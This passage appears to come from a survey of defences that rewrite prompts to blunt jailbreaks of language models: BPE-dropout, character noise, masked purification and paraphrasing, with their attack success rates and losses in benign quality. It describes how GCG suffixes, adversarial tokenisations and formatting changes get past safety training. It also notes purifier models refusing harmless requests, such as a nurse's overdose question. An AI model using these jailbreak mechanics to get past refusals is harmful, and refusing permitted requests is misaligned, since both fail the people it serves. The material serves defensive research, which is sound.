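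Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). To build a BPE tokeniser, a developer starts with a vocabulary of single characters (strictly, bytes), finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary. Repeating this many times produces an ordered list of merges. The tokeniser splits any new text into characters and applies the merges in that order, so the same text always gives the same tokens. Researchers call these tokens the text's canonical tokenisation.

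BPE-dropout skips merges at random, each with probability $p$. Suppose that a tokeniser's list includes these four merges, in this order:

> d + e → de
>
> s + h → sh
>
> a + de → ade
>
> sh + ade → shade

Normally, the four merges turn "shade" into one token. If dropout skips the third merge, the tokeniser never forms "ade", so the fourth merge has nothing to join and the model receives three tokens, "sh", "a" and "de". Dropout skips merges at random at each place in the text, so the same word can be one token in one sentence and several in the next. With $p=0$ the tokens are the usual ones, and with $p=1$ every character is a separate token.

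For a text $x$ and a vocabulary $V$, the possible tokenisations are

$$\mathcal{T}(x)=\{t\in V^{*}:\mathrm{decode}(t)=x\},$$

where $V^{*}$ is the set of all token sequences. Their number grows exponentially with the length of the text, but models learn almost entirely from the canonical one. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, accordingly place all the others outside the training distribution.

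A defender who can only send text through a company's interface generally can't use this method, because the company's tokeniser would split the text into its usual tokens.

### BPE-dropout against GCG

Jain and colleagues tried BPE-dropout in 2023 because they suspected that a GCG suffix depends on a particular combination of tokens. They tested dropout rates from 0.2 to 0.8, averaging four runs at each, and 0.4 worked best on Vicuna and Guanaco, the two models they had used to optimise the suffix. At 0.4, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. On Falcon, which has a different vocabulary, it rose from 70% to 78%.

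The AlpacaEval win rate fell from 54.41% to 47.64% on Vicuna and from 53.23% to 48.94% on Guanaco. This is a poor trade-off, because users got noticeably worse answers while half of the attacks still worked. SmoothLLM, by comparison, brought GCG's success rate on Vicuna below 1%. Raising the dropout rate didn't solve the problem. In one example at a rate of 0.8, Vicuna replied that it wasn't sure what the user was asking. That stops the attack, but a model that can't interpret a harmful request would presumably also struggle with harmless ones.

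BPE-dropout can't split a token that is already a single character, so Jain and colleagues also tried attack strings made of separate characters. These strings did no better than the ordinary suffix against the defended Vicuna and Guanaco models, though the researchers hadn't optimised them with dropout switched on.

### How well models read text in pieces

Several studies have since tested newer models than those in that experiment. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, with the text split into normal tokens, randomly into smaller tokens, or into single characters. On average, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its performance with normal tokens when the splits were random and 90.8% when the text was split into characters. Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%.

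The losses varied widely across models and tasks. With random splits, Qwen lost 1.8 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but 16.8 on Winograd, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. OLMo lost 37.4 points on ARC-Challenge. When Zheng and colleagues varied the BPE-dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.9, performance generally fell as the token sequences got longer. Their main test drew its random splits uniformly from all the finer tokenisations, most of which consist of very short tokens, so BPE-dropout at 0.4 would probably have lowered these models' scores less.

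In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) compared models of different sizes on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. They made each character of a problem a separate token without changing the text. The table gives percentage accuracy for seven of the nine models.

| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
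| Qwen3-32B | 95.6 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 94.1 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8 | 69.6 |

The largest Qwen3 model in the table lost 2.6 points and the smallest lost 34.9. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 70B lost twice as much as the much smaller Qwen3-32B. The better models lost only a few correct answers in a hundred, even with the most extreme split possible.

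Those results are for English, and models perform less well in many other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi tested models in 27 languages on six tasks. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8% of its normal score on average, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. English scores were among the most stable, while Basque and Dutch scores were among those that fell most as the pieces got smaller. A developer who tests retokenisation only in English could badly underestimate how much it reduces performance in other languages.

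In a few languages, such as Bengali and Tamil, Qwen's tokeniser already splits text almost into single characters. Ghosh and Jyothi left these languages out of the main comparison because there was so little left to split. BPE-dropout could therefore hardly change a prompt in them, whether harmful or harmless.

Splitting also makes the input longer, which might hurt a model even if the tokens were familiar. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated their test on a multilingual version of ARC, using only splits whose length was within 5% of normal. Most of the drop in performance remained in most languages. Because the text was the same and the length almost the same, the unfamiliar tokens are the main remaining explanation, so this is good evidence that distribution shift alone can make answers worse.

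It is less clear how much worse open-ended answers get. Zheng and colleagues found that models kept more of their performance on short-answer tasks than on multiple-choice ones, perhaps because the model's own reply is in normal tokens, which gives it familiar text to continue from. Ghosh and Jyothi found roughly the opposite. Zheng and colleagues also used AlpacaEval, where a judge compared answers to split prompts with answers to normal ones. A score of 50% would mean no difference, and with random splits Qwen scored 46.3% and Llama 44.3%.

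Unfamiliar tokens can even improve accuracy. Llama's tokeniser groups the digits of a number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right instead, as people do with commas, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Single-character tokens raised its accuracy at matching code to a description from 68.6% to 82.9%. So the effect on accuracy depends on how well the new form suits the task, as well as on the prompt's distance from the training distribution.

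### How models put the pieces back together

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, looked inside three models as they processed prompts split into characters. At each layer, they compared the model's internal state at every character with the vocabulary and took the five best-matching tokens. If $\mathcal{T}$ here stands for the set of tokens in the normal version of the prompt and $\mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}$ for all the tokens matched at layer $\ell$, the recovery score is

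$$R^{(\ell)}=\frac{|\mathcal{T}\cap\mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}.$$

At its best layer, Gemma-2-9B recovered about 96% of the normal tokens on each of four benchmarks. Llama-3.2-3B recovered 56–71% and Qwen2.5-7B 51–55%.

A model could rebuild words in this way without using them. To test that, Yang and colleagues removed the part of the internal state that pointed towards each rebuilt token. For a state $h$ and the token's direction $w_t$, scaled to length 1, the change is

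$$h\leftarrow h-\langle h,w_t\rangle\,w_t.$$

Accuracy dropped substantially when they did this from the early layers onwards, but hardly at all when they started late, presumably because the model had already used the words by then. Preventing the characters of a word from exchanging information in the early layers also reduced recovery and accuracy.

The recovery score doesn't explain why performance drops less in some models than in others. Qwen had the lowest recovery scores of the three models but lost only 2.3 points on ARC-Easy, while Llama lost 35.8.

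This repair process may also weaken the defence. If a model can rebuild "shade" from three pieces, it might rebuild some of the tokens in a GCG suffix, which would help explain why half of the attacks survived BPE-dropout. This is a guess, since Yang and colleagues studied question answering, not attacks.

A model can read the pieces correctly and still produce a poor answer. Zheng and colleagues found that base models, which have had pretraining but no instruction tuning, replied to split prompts with garbled text. Asked for a recipe, one began "I aam glade tio hear", though it had apparently understood that the person asking liked to host guests.

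They then gave a base and an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B two small tests. Both could repeat a word split into unusual tokens, with accuracies of 90.8% and 92.0%. But when shown a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word split into unusual tokens, they picked out the misspelled one only 48.2% and 55.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both versions seem to treat unusual tokens as spelling mistakes. A base model continues text containing such mistakes in the same style, whereas instruction tuning teaches a model to answer in clean prose even when the user types badly.

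### Noise between the characters

Zhuo and colleagues designed a countermeasure against students who paste exam questions into a chatbot. It inserts invisible Unicode characters after every visible one. The question looks the same on screen, but the model receives single-character tokens with noise between them. No information is lost, because deleting the invisible characters restores the question exactly.

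Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 94.1% to 43.4% with one invisible character after each visible one, to 4.7% with two, and to 2.6% with three. Splitting the text into single-character tokens without adding invisible characters had reduced it only to 91.4%. So a change of form can greatly reduce a model's accuracy even when the prompt still contains all the information needed to answer.

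Changing the prompt recovered some of the model's lost accuracy. With one invisible character per visible one, telling the model to remove the noise first raised accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and showing it one worked example raised accuracy to 78.8%. Some models lost less accuracy to begin with. DeepSeek-Reasoner, which reasons at length before answering, scored 88.5% with one noise character per visible character and 70.6% with three, compared with 94.4% on clean text.

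Noise drawn from many different characters did more harm than one character repeated. Noise was also more harmful in longer text. A long, irrelevant introduction barely affected Qwen's accuracy on clean text (93.2%), but accuracy fell to 5.2% when a noise character was added after each character of the combined text. Visible noise was generally worse than invisible noise, and a single letter "A" after every character reduced accuracy to 3.2%. The tokeniser had joined many of the As to neighbouring characters, producing misleading tokens. When Zhuo and colleagues forced the same text into single-character tokens, this extra loss disappeared, so here unusual splitting made the prompt easier to read.

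Real rewriters add far less noise. For example, Reš and colleagues insert punctuation at chosen points, which leaves most words intact. Typing errors, like SmoothLLM's edits, also remove information. In *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024), randomly adding, deleting and replacing characters hurt models more than reordering existing characters. Shuffling whole tokens generally did less harm than either.

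### Whether refusals suffer more than abilities

Jain and colleagues suspected that splitting text into unusual tokens weakens refusals, which models learn only on normal tokens, more than it weakens abilities. If so, retokenisation would make a model less safe when people ask directly for harmful content.

The paper's own figures don't show that refusals declined more than abilities. On Vicuna, the share of harmful requests that failed without an attack fell from 94% to 89%, a relative loss of about 5%, while the AlpacaEval win rate fell by about 12% of its value. On Guanaco, the relative losses were about 3% and 8%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, though, and the near doubling of harmful answers on Vicuna may matter more than a few lost AlpacaEval comparisons.

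Even if safety training never included unusual tokens, that alone doesn't explain why refusals would carry over to them less well. Ordinary instruction tuning didn't include them either, yet Zheng and colleagues found that the ability to follow instructions still carried over. The most likely reason for the difference is that models learn to refuse from a narrower range of examples.

Other studies had mixed results. Geh and colleagues (2025) showed that deliberately chosen tokenisations can get harmful requests past a model's safety training, although a defender who splits text at random wouldn't normally produce the worst case. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) found that small formatting changes weakened refusals in six of eight open models, but not in Llama 2 or Llama 3. In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (2026), the share of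 200 prompts that drew harmful answers from Qwen-3-4B, judged by a strict standard, stayed between 0.5% and 3%, about the size of the error margin.

Splitting text into unusual tokens sometimes weakens a model's refusals, but it is unproven that it weakens them more than the model's abilities. A fair test would apply the same random splitting to harmless tasks and harmful requests, using the same current models for both.

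If the gap is real, training on unusual tokens might close it, as Jain and colleagues suggested. Two studies from 2026 tried such training, but to improve accuracy on multiple-choice questions rather than refusals.

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on questions about the letters in words. After training on normal tokens, the model's accuracy fell by 29.8% when the test questions were randomly split. Training it instead on ten different random splits of each of 10,000 examples kept its accuracy almost constant however finely the test questions were split, and it did no worse on normal tokens. Putting ten split examples in the prompt of a larger Llama model, with no training, helped less. Accuracy on split letter questions rose from 72.3% to as much as 80.7%, but gains on general benchmarks were at most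 a few points.

The benefit was much smaller when Ghosh and Jyothi trained Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions and tested it across languages. Training on 30 copies of each question in a range of tokenisations raised accuracy from 78.3% to 81.8% on normal tokens and from 71.8% to 74.8% on random splits. The relative loss from splitting hardly changed, at 8.5% before training and 8.6% after, although they describe the result as better robustness. Training on 30 copies in normal tokens gave 81.2% and 73.7% on the same two tests, so most of the improvement came from the extra training rather than the unusual tokens.

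## Masking words and having a model fill them in

Purification masks some of the words in a prompt and has a language model fill them in, so the target model receives ordinary-looking text that the user only partly wrote. Retokenisation, by contrast, keeps all of the prompt's information but makes its form unfamiliar.

### From pixels to words

The idea comes from image classification, where an attacker can change the label a classifier gives a photograph by altering its pixels in a pattern too faint to notice. A purifier first adds random noise to the attacked image $x$:

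$$x'=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

A generative model then removes the noise. Because the model learned from clean images, it should also remove the attacker's pattern. A 2018 version used a generative adversarial network, but by 2022 researchers had moved on to diffusion models, which create images by removing noise in many small steps. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, found that adding more noise lowered accuracy on ordinary images, while adding less let more attacks through. Their own attack, which optimises through the purifier, beat the defence far more often than earlier attacks.

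A purifier is meant to move an unusual input back towards the training distribution. Chen and colleagues describe smoothing defences for text in the same way.

A text purifier has to add noise by corrupting whole tokens, either masking them or replacing them with others, because a word can't be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. The number a tokeniser assigns to a token is only a label, so a small change to it can produce an unrelated token.

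This makes a single round of purification much less thorough than for images. Pixel noise changes every pixel slightly, whereas masking removes some words completely and leaves the rest unchanged, including any the attacker planted. Suppose an attacker has changed five words and the purifier masks each word with probability 30%. It masks at least one of the five in 83% of copies ($1-0.7^5$), but all five in only 0.2% ($0.3^5$). Text purifiers therefore usually make several copies and combine the results.

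### Purifiers for text classifiers

Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, were, to their knowledge, the first to try this on text. Their defence makes ten copies of the input, replaces random words in each with masks, and inserts extra masks between words. BERT, a small model from 2018 that learned by predicting masked words, fills them in. A classifier $F_c$ scores each refilled copy $\hat X_i$, and the average score decides the label:

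$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{softmax}\big(F_c(\hat X_i)\big).$$

They trained one model to both fill in the masked words and classify the text, and added adversarial training, which exposes a model to worst-case disturbances as it learns.

The main attack in this line of work is TextFooler. It finds the words that most affect the classifier's score and tries near-synonyms for them, up to $K$ per word, until the label changes. The usual tasks are sorting short news items into four topics (AG News) and sorting film reviews into positive and negative (IMDB).

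Using several copies was essential. In a test on 100 reviews without the combined training, accuracy under TextFooler was 72% with several copies and 20% with one. Using one copy also lowered accuracy on clean text from 94% to 87%. The sample is small, but the drop suggests that a single refill can cause errors even on text nobody has attacked.

In *MaskPure*, Gietz and Kalita (2024) masked 30% of the tokens in each of 11 copies of the input. They filled the gaps with a separate BERT model, fine-tuned on the task's training text to keep the refilled text closer to the original distribution. On AG News with $K=50$, accuracy under attack was 53.5% when they averaged the copies' scores and 84.0% when they took a majority vote and reported only the winning label.

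The masking and refilling were the same in both cases. TextFooler uses changes in the model's scores to guide its word replacements, and a label alone gives it very little information. Much of MaskPure's protection therefore seems to come from hiding the scores, which a defender could do without rewriting the input.

*DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) returns to Gaussian noise, applying it inside the classifier. The classifier's encoder turns a text into a hidden state, an array of numbers that can change by small amounts. DiffuseDef makes ten copies of this state, adds one step of noise to each, and denoises them in five steps with a small diffusion layer. It then averages the results and classifies the average. The researchers trained the layer to predict noise added to the hidden states of clean text, and they kept the number of denoising steps low so that the result would stay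 close to the original state. DiffuseDef never changes the text, so it isn't strictly an input-rewriting defence, and it requires access to the classifier's internals.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of BERT classifiers, with TextFooler as the attack. The set-ups differ, so the table doesn't rank the defences.

| Defence and task | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, defended |
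|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Song and Qiu, AG News, $K=50$ | 92.0 | 90.6 | 19.4 | 34.9 |
| Li, Song and Qiu, IMDB, $K=50$ | 94.1 | 93.0 | 2.8 | 51.0 |
| MaskPure, AG News, $K=50$ | 95.9 | 95.6 | 16.5 | 84.0 |
| MaskPure, IMDB, $K=50$ | 92.7 | 94.0 | 0.9 | 64.0 |
| DiffuseDef, AG News | 94.4 | 94.8 | 10.2 | 84.5 |
| DiffuseDef, IMDB | 93.3 | 94.4 | 7.7 | 82.1 |

MaskPure's IMDB results come from only 100 reviews. The DiffuseDef figures include the effect of adversarial training, which alone gave 54.7% on AG News and 44.2% on IMDB under attack. Results also depend on the number of synonyms, $K$. With $K=12$, the defence by Li, Song and Qiu reached 61.5% on AG News and 81.5% on IMDB.

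Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Text Purification*, asked GPT-3.5 to write a new sentence with the same meaning as the attacked one, instead of filling in masks. BERT then classified 81.3% of AG News items correctly with $K=50$. However, the prompt gave GPT-3.5 the correct label, which a real defender wouldn't have. Accuracy was 78% without the instruction to write something that fits that label, and 52.7% with a plain request for a paraphrase. TextFooler also generated its texts against the undefended classifier, without searching for ones that survive the rewriting. The paper reports clean accuracy only for the classifier alone, so the results don't show how much rewriting lowers accuracy on ordinary text.

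### How much damage a label survives

Across the defences in the table, clean accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points and sometimes rose. This isn't reassuring, because classification doesn't need most of the words in a text. In Gietz and Kalita's certification tests, MaskPure scored 96.0% on AG News with 10% of the tokens masked and 93.1% with 70% masked. RanMASK, an earlier defence that trains its classifier on masked text and doesn't fill in the masks, scored 91.1% with 90% masked. An AG News item averages about 40 words, so that classifier had about four unmasked words per item.

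A refill can change the meaning of a text without changing its label. Li, Song and Qiu give the example of a review whose writer keeps "running out of space on powerboards". TextFooler changed this to "working out of spaces", and one refill changed that to "working out of bed on powerboards". The classifier still classified the refilled review as positive with 78.5% confidence.

GPT-3.5 made a more serious error in a news item about falling consumer prices. In the original, prices fell as a sharp rise in energy costs reversed. TextFooler replaced "reversed" with "quashed", and GPT-3.5 then wrote that prices fell "due to a significant increase in energy costs". The sentence is fluent but has the cause backwards. The classifier correctly labelled it "business" with a confidence of 0.999.

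Both errors occurred in text that an attack had garbled, and the model would presumably do better with clean surrounding text. But even with perfect context, it can't reliably recover a detail that appears only in the masked word.

### Open-ended requests

For a chat model, such a detail may be the whole point of the request. Suppose a user types the first line below, and a purifier masks four of its 13 words, close to MaskPure's rate:

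> Original: Write a note to Priya saying that the 40 chairs have not arrived.
>
> Masked: Write a ____ to ____ saying that the ____ chairs have ____ arrived.
>
> Refilled: Write a letter to John saying that the new chairs have finally arrived.

Changing "note" to "letter" does little harm. With the other three changes, the user gets a letter that is addressed to the wrong person, leaves out the number and reports a delivery that never happened. A topic classifier would put the original and refilled requests in the same category, so this refill would count as a success on a benchmark like AG News.

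The masks don't have to fall this badly to cause trouble. If the purifier picks four of the 13 words at random, the chance that "Priya", "40" and "not" all escape is

$$\binom{10}{4}\Big/\binom{13}{4}=\frac{210}{715}\approx0.29.$$

In the other 71% of copies, the model must guess at least one of the three. It might well fill in "not" correctly, but it has no basis for predicting the name or the number. The defence by Li, Song and Qiu inserts extra masks between words, so the model could also add a "not" that the user never typed, as in "the chairs have ____ arrived".

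Combining results from several copies works for classifiers because the copies can all get the same label. Eleven letters about chairs will all differ, and the user gets only one of them. SmoothLLM has the same problem with essays and code, but its random character edits leave visible damage. A request for "3g0 words" gives the model some reason to ask what the user meant, while nothing about the refilled request above looks wrong.

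Low perplexity is therefore poor evidence that a harmless prompt has survived. An idealised purifier shows how poor. Let harmless prompts follow the distribution $P$, and let the purifier choose the positions $S$ to mask without looking at the words. Suppose it then fills them by sampling from the true probabilities, given the prompt's length and the words at the other positions, $\bar S$. Among prompts of a given length, the probability of ending up with the prompt $x'$ is

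$$P_T(x')=P(x'_{\bar S})\,P(x'_S\mid x'_{\bar S})=P(x').$$

Taken together, the purified prompts have exactly the same distribution as the originals, so there is no distribution shift. This holds at any mask rate. Even at 100%, when the purifier replaces the user's request with a random one of the same length, the average perplexity of the prompts doesn't change.

In practice, the models that fill in masked words tend to choose the most likely word instead of sampling, which should make prompts more ordinary and may even lower their perplexity. This probably harms people with unusual requests the most. To find the damage, a developer has to compare each purified prompt with its original, or compare the model's answers to the two.

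### The target model as its own purifier

A chat model can fill in the masks itself before it answers. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) proposed this because language models don't learn to handle random masks in their input. It used worked examples in the prompt to teach the model to fill the gaps fluently and keep the meaning. In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) simply instruct the model to do this, then run it on the completed copies and combine the results. Each copy requires two runs of the model instead of one.

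They tested classification with Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. On SST-2, which labels short film comments as positive or negative, accuracy on clean text was 89% with no defence, 84% with masks left in, and 90% with the masks filled. On AG News, the corresponding figures were 85%, 82% and 84%. Filling the masks also helped under attack. When DeepWordBug, which misspells words, targeted the defended model, accuracy on AG News was 58% with masks left in and 70% with them filled.

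On clean inputs, filling in the masks recovered most of the accuracy lost to masking. Alpaca filled the gaps using only the masked text and what it had learned in training, so the filled copies contained no more information about the original than the masked ones did. If the mask rates were comparable, most of the loss must therefore have come from distribution shift, because the form of masked text is unfamiliar to the model. The differences are small, though, and the extra run of the model may itself have helped.

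To test the defence against jailbreaks, Ji and colleagues collected GCG prompts that had worked on Vicuna-1.5-13B and counted how many the defended model refused. The table gives the percentage refused at different noise levels.

| Characters or words changed | SmoothLLM | Masks left in | Masks filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86 | 88 | 92 |
| 15% | 74 | 88 | 100 |
| 30% | 24 | 86 | 100 |

SmoothLLM's score collapsed because the model began to reply that it didn't understand the request, and the researchers counted only replies that recognised the request as harmful and refused it. Filling the masks kept the prompts readable even with 30% masked, although protection against PAIR, a fluent attack, was weaker. But a refusal, like a topic label, can still be correct after a refill changes the prompt's meaning. If a refill turns a request about one weapon into a request about another, the model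 should refuse both.

When the mask rate is high, Ji and colleagues' defence deletes the masks instead of filling them, because filling many gaps may change the text's meaning. They set the threshold for deletion at 60%. That may suit film comments, but it would be far too high for the note about the chairs. Their main experiments covered classification and jailbreaks, not the quality of answers to harmless open-ended requests.

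### Getting a model to fill only the gaps

Newer models are much better at following instructions, but Chen and colleagues found that even GPT-4o needed careful prompting to act as a purifier. With their early prompts, it sometimes edited words that nobody had masked. It also refused to restore some text as inappropriate, and filled a single mask with several words or left it empty.

Each of these failures could affect a harmless prompt. Extra edits can change words that were not masked. If the model filling in the masks refuses to restore a sensitive question, such as a nurse's question about drug overdoses, the target model may never receive it. Adding or omitting words can change how many conditions a request contains.

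The final prompt told the model to leave visible words alone, put exactly one word in each gap, and return any text without masks unchanged. It also explained that the request might be harmful and that a safety detector needed an accurate copy. An example and an instruction to ignore irrelevant metadata also helped. Smaller models still couldn't do the task reliably. Vicuna often repeated the system prompt, Llama-2 echoed parts of the instructions, and Llama-3 sometimes returned "(no output)".

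Chen and colleagues then compared purifiers by the average certified radius, in tokens, that they gave a Llama-3-8B harm detector.

| Purifier | Masking, whole prompt | Random replacement, whole prompt | Masking, suffix test | Random replacement, suffix test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text diffusion model | 1.82 | 1.54 | 6.57 | 6.41 |
| GPT-4o | 2.76 | 1.42 | 6.30 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
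| Vicuna | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o did well with masks and much worse with random replacement in the suffix test, where the noise was heavier. A mask shows the purifier where the damage is, but with random replacement it has to work out which words are wrong. GPT-4o changed too many words, often replacing harmful ones with harmless ones. A purifier could presumably also over-correct a rare surname or product code in an ordinary prompt.

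None of these radii measures benign utility, and GPT-4o's 2.76 partly reflects its habit of guessing harmful words from the context.

### Text diffusion models as purifiers

The diffusion model in that comparison, published in 2023, generates text by repairing corrupted tokens over many steps. It is probably a better purifier than Llama-3 because a prompt with masked or random tokens resembles its training inputs, while Llama-3 relies only on an instruction.

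Few others seem to have used text diffusion models in this way. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) surveyed diffusion-based defences and found three for text classifiers: the 2022 mask-and-refill method, MaskPure and DiffuseDef. They say the 2022 method isn't a true diffusion model, and MaskPure uses the same kind of single-step filling. They also describe DiffuGuard, which protects chat models that write by filling in masks. It changes how those models generate a reply without changing the prompt, and it reduced the average ASR of six kinds of jailbreak from 47.9% to 14.7%.

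Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that nobody has tested the text defences in their survey against an attacker who optimises through the purifier, as Kang and colleagues did for image defences. The accuracies under attack given above may therefore overstate how robust the defences are.

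## Paraphrasing, summarising and translating back

A paraphraser is a language model that restates the whole prompt in new words before the target model reads it. Unlike a model that has to guess masked words, it sees everything the user typed, so it could keep every name, number and condition. In practice it drops or changes some of them, and how many depends on the paraphraser, its instructions and how detailed the request is.

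### Why a suffix rarely survives

Paraphrasing can break a GCG suffix without changing the meaning of the request, because the suffix depends on its exact tokens and the request can be worded in many ways. If a paraphraser copied each token of a 20-token suffix independently with probability 0.8, which is a high estimate for gibberish, it would reproduce the whole suffix in only about 1% of its paraphrases ($0.8^{20}\approx0.012$).

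In one example from Jain and colleagues, the prompt was a request for a plan to break into a network and steal data, followed by a GCG suffix. ChatGPT's paraphrase omitted the whole suffix and added the word "illegally". Vicuna complied with the original prompt but refused the paraphrase.

Paraphrasing doesn't always remove the adversarial suffix, though. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, had Vicuna-13B paraphrase 100 GCG prompts and sorted the results by hand. Vicuna removed the suffix in 17 cases and turned it into a readable instruction in the other 83, most often to use a particular output format (25 cases) or to answer in code (23). One suffix contained the fragments "laughedcially" and "mathematics", and the paraphrase asked for mathematical concepts and a humorous approach. The undefended model's reply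 to the original gibberish had the same theme.

To check that this wasn't a coincidence, Ji and colleagues showed people one reply and paraphrases of two prompts that made the same harmful request with different suffixes. People matched the reply to the right paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So at least some suffixes seem to have meaning for the model, and a paraphrase can preserve that meaning. The paraphrase is then a jailbreak in ordinary language, but evidently a weak one, since most GCG attacks fail once a model has paraphrased them.

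Paraphrasing could also cause problems for users with harmless requests. A paraphraser that turns a GCG suffix into meaningful prose might do the same to a part number or a line from an error log.

### The 2023 test and its benign cost

Jain and colleagues gave ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) the instruction "paraphrase the following sentences:" followed by the prompt. They set the temperature, which controls how random the wording is, to 0.7 and capped each paraphrase at 100 tokens. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

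| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, paraphrased | Harmful request with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79 | 5 | 5 |
| Guanaco-7B | 96 | 33 | 31 |
| Alpaca-7B | 96 | 88 | 95 |

Paraphrasing can remove an attack, but the target model still has to refuse the harmful request that remains. With paraphrasing, Vicuna and Guanaco treated harmful requests almost exactly as they did when no attack was attached. It did little for Alpaca, which complied with 95% of harmful requests even without an attack.

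Alpaca's rate was slightly below 95% because ChatGPT identified some of the prompts as harmful and refused to paraphrase them. Alpaca then received ChatGPT's apology instead of the request.

AlpacaEval performance on harmless instructions fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and by 15% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues attribute part of the loss to ChatGPT sometimes answering a prompt instead of rewording it. The cap of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words, probably contributed too. A user who pasted in a long email and asked for a reply would lose most of the email.

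They also suspected that paraphrasing would do more damage to prompts with worked examples, though they didn't test this. A user might list three customer messages, each labelled "refund" or "repair", and leave a fourth for the model to label. The model picks up the task from the repeated layout. A paraphraser could merge the examples into a paragraph, change "repair" to "fix" in one of them, or label the fourth message itself.

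Later studies differ on how much paraphrasing reduces performance on benign prompts. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) concludes that paraphrasing MT-Bench prompts had little impact. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the preprint on suffixes, reports large losses on four other benchmarks. The MT-Bench rows are marks out of 10, and the rest are percentages.

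| Benchmark and model | Original prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Vicuna | 6.80 | 6.69 |
| MT-Bench, GPT-3.5 | 8.71 | 8.43 |
| AlpacaEval, Vicuna | 86.9 | 72.2 |
| AlpacaEval, GPT-3.5 | 94.8 | 84.8 |
| IFEval, Vicuna | 46.8 | 29.8 |
| IFEval, GPT-3.5 | 64.3 | 52.7 |
| OpenBookQA, Vicuna | 76.4 | 55.2 |
| OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| PIQA, Vicuna | 68.4 | 34.8 |
| PIQA, GPT-3.5 | 81.2 | 71.4 |

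Part of the disagreement must come from how the benchmarks score replies. An MT-Bench grader gives one overall mark, so a well-written reply that ignores a length limit can still score well, whereas IFEval checks whether the reply meets the limit.

Vicuna's PIQA score is oddly low, because even a model that misunderstood the questions should get about 50% by guessing between the two options. Many of the replies presumably named neither option, perhaps because the paraphraser had reworded the options, left them out or answered the question itself. That would be a failure of this particular paraphraser and its instructions. In another set-up from the same study, Vicuna paraphrased its own prompts and scored 49.6% on PIQA and 40.7% on IFEval, which are still losses but much smaller ones.

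### A detailed request, paraphrased

Suppose a housing manager types the first of these prompts. The other two are invented, but they include only changes that a paraphraser or summariser would ordinarily make.

> Original: Write a notice telling residents that the water will be off on 14 March from 9:00 to 11:30. Use exactly three bullet points and no more than 60 words. End with this line, unchanged: Ref WS-0417/b
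>
> Paraphrase: Draft a short announcement informing residents of a water outage on the morning of 14 March. Use bullet points and give the reference number WS-0417B at the end.
>
> Summary: Notify residents of the water outage on 14 March.

| Requirement | In the paraphrase | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Kept | Kept |
| 9:00 to 11:30 | "The morning" | Lost |
| Exactly three bullet points | Bullet points, any number | Lost |
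| No more than 60 words | "Short" | Lost |
| Last line "Ref WS-0417/b" | Different string, no fixed line | Lost |

Most people would call the paraphrase fair, but a target model that followed it perfectly could still write a notice of five bullet points and 90 words, with no times and a reference number that matches nothing in the manager's files. Both rewritten prompts are fluent, so the notice is bad because the rewriting lost information, not because of distribution shift.

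Paraphrasing is especially likely to damage text that has to keep its exact wording, such as code, quotations and file names. The damage might be worst when a user asks for a paragraph to be proofread, because the paraphraser would probably correct the mistakes that the user wanted pointed out.

Small risks also add up. If each of five requirements had an independent 90% chance of surviving a paraphrase, all five would survive only 59% of the time ($0.9^5$).

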